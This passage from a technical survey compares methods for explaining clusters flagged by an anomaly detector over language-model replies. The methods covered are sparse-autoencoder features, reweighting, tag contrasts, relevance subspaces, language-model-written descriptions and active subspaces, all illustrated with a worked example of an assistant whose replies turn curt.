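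Some directions have a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each collection into five groups by position along a neuron and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Within a single collection, 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. Only 1.9 per cent showed it in all four collections. The researchers therefore distinguish three kinds of concept. Global concepts follow the same direction everywhere, dataset-level concepts follow it only in one kind of text, and local concepts form a cluster but have no direction.

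What a direction means across a dataset may be enough to describe one week's replies from one company. But a direction might separate curt replies from warm ones when customers write about deliveries, and large sums from small ones when they write about refunds. Neither description would then fit the whole cluster. Reading the replies at each end of the direction separately for each subject would reveal this.

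### Regions with their own directions

More recent work has made local structure the starting point. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, describe a language model's activations as thousands of overlapping clouds of points. Each cloud has a centre μₖ and ten directions of its own, the columns of a matrix Wₖ, so that an activation in cloud k is approximately

x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz,

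where z gives its position within the cloud. The researchers fitted this description to 100 million activations at a time, from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

One region of Llama's activations covers film genres, and its directions separate fantasy adventures, television comedies and detective stories. Another centres on the word "National", and its directions separate sports leagues from government committees. The same step could mean different things in different regions, which may partly explain what happened with neuron 221. Rotating the ten axes within a region doesn't change the fit, so Shafran and colleagues interpret the subspace as a whole. We should do the same with eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are nearly equal.

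They also measured the share of each activation made up of parts that people or a language model could interpret, which was 0.96 for regions and 0.29 for sparse autoencoders. But the two figures come from different tests. For a position within a region, people judged whether an activation's nearest neighbours shared a concept that the furthest points lacked. For an autoencoder, a language model judged whether a feature's existing description suited the text. Bolukbasi and colleagues' results suggest that neighbours share a topic almost anywhere, so the test for regions may be easier to pass.

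For a flagged cluster, this method would show which regions the outputs fall in and how they differ from other outputs there. It needs a large collection of activations but no detector. It may also divide one anomaly among several regions. In 61 per cent of cases, at least one of a region's three nearest neighbours had the same theme. A tone that occurs with every subject would probably be spread even more widely.

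### Translating a direction into labelled features

We can use a sparse autoencoder to put a direction into words, because each of its features can have a verbal label. If an autoencoder exists for the activations the detector uses, we can list the features whose directions are closest to the detector's, as Tiwari and colleagues did for their truth probe. This list describes the filter, though, and may include suppressors, so we should apply the covariance correction first if we want to describe what the outputs share.

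If the detector uses embeddings from a separate encoder, we can connect its direction to labelled features by computing those features for the same texts. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) have Llama 3.3 70B read each text, whichever model wrote it. A sparse autoencoder converts Llama's activations into 65,536 features, and the researchers record each feature's highest value in the text. We could then look for features that appear more often in texts further along the detector's direction.

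The weak point is the labels, each of which a language model writes after seeing ten phrases that activate the feature and ten that don't. When Jiang and colleagues compared ordinary replies with ones written in an "organized" tone, one of the features that differed most was labeled "Q/A transition points in educational content". Rewriting the labels with examples from a given kind of text improved searches of similar texts, so a label, like the meaning of neuron 221, depends partly on which data is used.

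Some features have no label. Jiang and colleagues found labels for 61,521 of the 65,536 features, and they suggest the rest may be missing because Goodfire, the company that supplied the autoencoder, had removed many harmful features. Someone investigating an anomaly could need those features.

A language model can also describe the direction from examples. It might read 20 replies from each end and propose that the top ones are curter. A second model then rates new replies for curtness without being given their positions. If the ratings rise steadily along the direction, and do so for deliveries and refunds separately, the description is good.

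### A cluster with a phrase and a tone

All these methods start with a direction and then describe it in words. Other methods compare the flagged outputs with normal ones directly.

Suppose that last month a fifth of the polite assistant's 10,000 replies thanked the customer for waiting, a fifth were curt, and the two properties were unrelated, so 400 replies had both. This week, 500 of the 10,000 replies are anomalous, and all of them are curt and thank the customer for waiting. The other 9,500 are like last month's. Now 2,400 replies thank the customer for waiting, 2,400 are curt, and 880 have both properties. An ideal detector gives these 880 replies a score of log 2.2, or 0.79, and all others a score of log 0.95, or −0.05. The flagged cluster therefore contains the 500 anomalous replies and 380 that would have appeared anyway.

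According to Amram and colleagues, one of the simplest ways to interpret an excess is to compare the distribution of each feature. Here that would show that every flagged reply contains the thanks and is curt, whereas a fifth of last month's replies contained the thanks and a fifth were curt. But someone has to choose the features in advance. Comparing features one at a time also wouldn't show that the combination matters, since the thanks and the curtness each rose by only 20 per cent while the combination more than doubled. Plotting two features at once would reveal it, but 100 features make 4,950 pairs.

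Permutation importance, the shuffling method used at CMS, also treats features one at a time. If we give each flagged reply the value of "thanks" from a random reply from last month, the thanks disappear four times out of five, and the average score falls by 0.67. Shuffling the tone lowers the score by the same amount. Shuffling both independently lowers it by only 0.81, far less than the sum of the two effects, because losing either property is enough to remove the high score. The usual procedure never shuffles two features together to make this comparison. Permutation importance also needs features that we can change separately, unlike the coordinates of an embedding.

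Reweighting is less familiar but probably more useful for text. A detector's score f estimates a log density ratio, so weighting each reference output by e^f should make the reference set resemble the inspected set. We can then measure any property of the reweighted outputs, including properties that were never inputs to the detector. The table compares the ideal detector with one that detects only the thanks.

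| Replies that | Last month | This week | Last month, reweighted by the ideal detector | Last month, reweighted by the detector of thanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thank the customer for waiting | 20% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Are curt | 20% | 24% | 24% | 20% |
| Do both | 4% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 4.8% |

The last column shows that the second detector has missed the change in tone. Reweighting therefore distinguishes between how the outputs differ and what the detector has learned, without using gradients. But someone must still think to measure curtness, and reweighting cannot create a property that the reference set lacks. For example, Dante never wrote "Poca sapienza è", so reweighting his lines could never reproduce Llama's use of the phrase.

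### Contrasts between tags

If every output already has descriptive tags, an explanation can consist of tags from the start. *CXAD* (Davidson, Kennedy and Ravi, 2025) looks for tags that contrast the outliers as a group with the normal examples. Davidson, Kennedy and Ravi argue that most explanation methods suit anomaly detection poorly because they explain why an individual example belongs to a category, whereas an anomaly stands out by differing from the normal examples.

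They define three versions of the problem. The two that treat the outliers as one group have fast exact algorithms. The third, for data with several kinds of anomaly, is computationally intractable in general, and they solve it with integer linear programming, which is standard but can be slow. They tested the methods on images, hate speech and the COMPAS fairness data, where the correct explanations were clear or well known.

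For the curt replies, the method should find both properties if "thanks the customer for waiting" and "curt" are among the tags. Without a tag for tone, its explanation can't include tone. An active subspace can include a property that nobody has named, but it doesn't provide a name for it. The two approaches are hard to combine directly. *Coverage-based Outlier Explanation* (2019) notes that methods that search for subspaces of continuous features do not give good results when applied directly to tags.

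### Subspaces chosen by relevance

Chormai and colleagues, who choose subspaces of activations for their relevance to a network's prediction, offer the closest alternative to an active subspace. Their *principal relevant component analysis* (PRCA) uses the leading eigenvectors of

E[acᵀ + caᵀ],

where a is a vector of activations and c measures how the network's output responds to them. In the simplest version, c is the gradient. The gradient matrix would be E[ccᵀ], which ignores where the activations are. PRCA instead favours directions along which the activations are large and also raise the output.

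For a shifted cluster, suppose we measure activations relative to the normal average and average over the anomalies. The mean of a is then the pattern μ, and c is the filter g = Σ⁻¹μ everywhere. The matrix becomes μgᵀ + gμᵀ, whose leading eigenvector lies exactly halfway between μ and g. For the long-winded replies, the filter is 42 degrees from the pattern, so PRCA's direction is 21 degrees from each. PRCA therefore reduces the suppressor's influence but does not remove it.

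Chormai and colleagues tested PRCA on image classifiers. They kept only one direction of a layer's activations, used it to rank the parts of each picture by relevance, and removed those parts in order. The faster the evidence for the correct class disappeared, the lower the score. On one version of the VGG-16 network, PRCA scored 5.4, compared with 7.9 for PCA and 9.3 for a random direction. PRCA's single direction also did slightly better than using all the layer's activations, which scored 6.0.

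A second method, *disentangled relevant subspace analysis* (DRSA), divides the activations into several subspaces, each highly relevant to some examples. For the class "basketball", four subspaces highlighted the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball, so each could be named by looking at the picture. In a reply, DRSA could highlight the words of thanks, but a curt tone has no single location. DRSA would also struggle to separate the two properties using only the flagged replies, because they all have both.

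Both methods require access to a layer inside the detector. They may produce better directions to name, but their output is still a set of directions that someone has to put into words.

### Descriptions written by a language model

The most direct approach is to show a language model examples from both groups and ask how they differ. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a general task called D5. In the paper's system, GPT-3 reads a few texts from each collection and proposes 60 descriptions. A smaller model judges how well each description fits individual texts, and the system drops descriptions that don't fit one collection clearly better than the other. Human judges then check the remaining descriptions on texts the system has not seen.

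Let T(h, x) be a judge's certainty, from 0 to 1, that description h is true of text x. The *validity* of h is its average certainty in collection A minus that in collection B:

V(h) = E_A[T(h, x)] − E_B[T(h, x)].

With perfect judges, three descriptions of the polite assistant's replies would have these values:

| Description | This week against last month | Flagged cluster against last month |
|---|---|---|
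| Thanks the customer for waiting | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Is curt | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Thanks the customer for waiting in a curt tone | 0.048 | 0.96 |

Based on the middle column, a random sample of 20 replies from this week would contain fewer than two with both properties, so a language model would be unlikely to identify them. A detector helps because all 20 replies in a flagged sample would have both.

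The last column is a poor test of whether anything has changed, because the detector selected these replies for having both properties. The test has to use the full sets. An exact description is more informative and also easier to confirm. At D5's p-value threshold of 0.001, confirming a change takes roughly 500 new replies from each period for the combined description and 2,000 for either property alone.

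Zhong and colleagues also found that their system gave the correct answer 12 per cent more often when it was given the user's goal. They tested this on 300 artificial problems they had built, in which the collections differed in one relevant way and one distracting way. For example, one collection might be mostly about sport and the other about art, while one was in English and the other in French. Nobody can state the goal so precisely when the anomaly is unknown. Zhong and colleagues warn that their system finds correlations, not causes, so it does not show what in the model produced the outputs.

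### How accurate are the descriptions?

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, apply a stricter form of this approach to two versions of a model. They group prompts by subject, give both versions the same prompts, and have a language model write one description of the difference from about 20 pairs of replies in one group. Another language model is given the description and an unseen reply, and rates which version the reply fits better. It is not told which version wrote the reply. A correction for multiple tests limits the share of false descriptions that pass.

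To test the method, they secretly instructed one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to adopt one of 36 personas. The descriptions separated the two copies' replies with an average AUROC of 0.94 on prompts from the same group and 0.88 on prompts from other groups. The 0.88 helps check for the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found, because a description that holds for only one subject would do badly on prompts from other groups.

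Nearly every group of prompts (98.8 per cent) produced a description that passed the statistical test, but only 65 per cent produced one that identified the persona. The others usually named a related but less specific trait. For example, "is curt" would be true of the polite assistant's cluster and would pass the test, but it misses half of what the replies share. The descriptions that identified the persona had a higher average AUROC (0.96 compared with 0.90), so comparing the scores of several candidates should help to find one that does.

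The results were weaker for real changes to a model. When the researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on another model's reasoning, 108 of 135 descriptions passed on one set of prompts, with an AUROC of 0.74 on the same group and 0.69 on other groups. For a model with edited facts, 41 passed, and the AUROCs were 0.63 and 0.57.

None of these figures measures how well the method would find a rare anomaly. A persona can affect every reply, but only 5 per cent of this week's replies are anomalous, so even a description that fits every anomaly and no normal reply would have an AUROC of only 0.525 on the full sets (0.5 + λ/2). The method would need a detector to select the replies first, and nobody seems to have measured how well the two work together.

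*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares models by how easily each one generates a given piece of text. It finds very specific contexts in which one model does better, such as "were" in "if you were" or exclamation marks after emotional statements. It might therefore detect that this week's assistant has become more likely to write words of thanks, but a tone that affects the whole reply seems harder to detect.

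### Counting features instead of asking

Jiang and colleagues use their autoencoder features for the same task. They count how many texts in each collection activate each feature and list the features whose counts differ most. In tests with known answers, GPT-5 compared the top five features with the true difference between the collections and gave 1 point for a match, 0.5 for a related feature and 0 for an unrelated one. The average score was 0.75 for film descriptions of different genres and 0.8 for replies in different tones.

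On replies from real models, this approach found larger differences than asking a language model directly, which cost two to eight times as much. For example, it found that xAI's Grok-4 clarified ambiguities in questions 20 percentage points more often than other leading models. For the flagged cluster, it should list the thanks and the curtness near the top if the autoencoder has learned both and both have clear labels. Across all of this week's replies, each would rise by only 4 points, and many ordinary changes could rank higher.

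The researchers also search for pairs of features that occur together unexpectedly often. They added ten texts with planted combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, to 990 ordinary ones. Their method recovered the combinations, while a language model that read the whole collection found them only when the texts were in certain orders. Their measure is close to 1 when two properties almost always appear together. It would be only about 0.17 for the thanks and the curt tone, because most curt replies contain no thanks and most replies with thanks are not curt. One of their analyses covered only pairs above 0.6, which would have excluded this pair.

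In another case, the method helped trace a phrase to its origin. In the training data for Tulu 3, a model built on Llama 3.1 8B, mathematical prompts tended to come with replies containing "I hope it is correct". Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts to see what triggered the phrase. Tulu 3 used it when a problem had several parts and involved a character, sometimes even in coding questions. The standard Llama 3.1 8B Instruct never used it. The phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that wrote the training examples. The new prompts were needed to establish what triggered the phrase, because the feature counts had only suggested where to look.

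### What an active subspace adds

If the replies in a flagged cluster share one obvious phrase, a language model that reads 20 of them will probably name it, and an active subspace adds little. An active subspace is more useful for the curt replies with thanks, because the detector responds to the combination of curtness and thanks.

Let x₁ be 1 if a reply contains the thanks and 0 if it doesn't, and let x₂ do the same for curtness. The ideal score is then

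f = 0.84x₁x₂ − 0.05.

If a learned score varies smoothly between these values in the same way, its gradient is (0.84x₂, 0.84x₁), which equals (0.84, 0.84) at every flagged reply. The gradient matrix averaged over the cluster has one non-zero eigenvalue, 1.41, and its eigenvector weights the two properties equally. The analysis finds this direction without a list of candidate features or a search through thousands of pairs.

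The eigenvector gives only the sum x₁ + x₂, but a plot of the score against this sum shows whether one property is enough. The score is −0.05 when the sum is 0 or 1 and 0.79 when it is 2, so the detector responds only when both properties are present. A description such as "curt or thanks the customer for waiting" would therefore be wrong, even though it is true of every flagged reply.

We can also use an active subspace to measure how much of the detector's behaviour a description leaves out. The direction for the thanks accounts for half of the squared slope, so a description that mentions only the thanks leaves out the other half. Suppose the detector also has a slope of 0.6 along an unnamed direction at right angles to both properties. The total squared slope rises to 1.77, and the thanks and the curtness together account for 80 per cent of it. Once null runs have shown that the unnamed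 direction is not noise, we can sort the replies by their position along it and try to name it too.

We could get a similar figure more simply by having a language model rate each reply for thanks and curtness, predicting the detector's score from the ratings, and reporting the share of the score's variance that they explain. This doesn't require gradients, and variance is easier to interpret than squared slope. But it works only after someone has thought of the two properties, whereas the eigenvalues can show beforehand how many combinations to look for.
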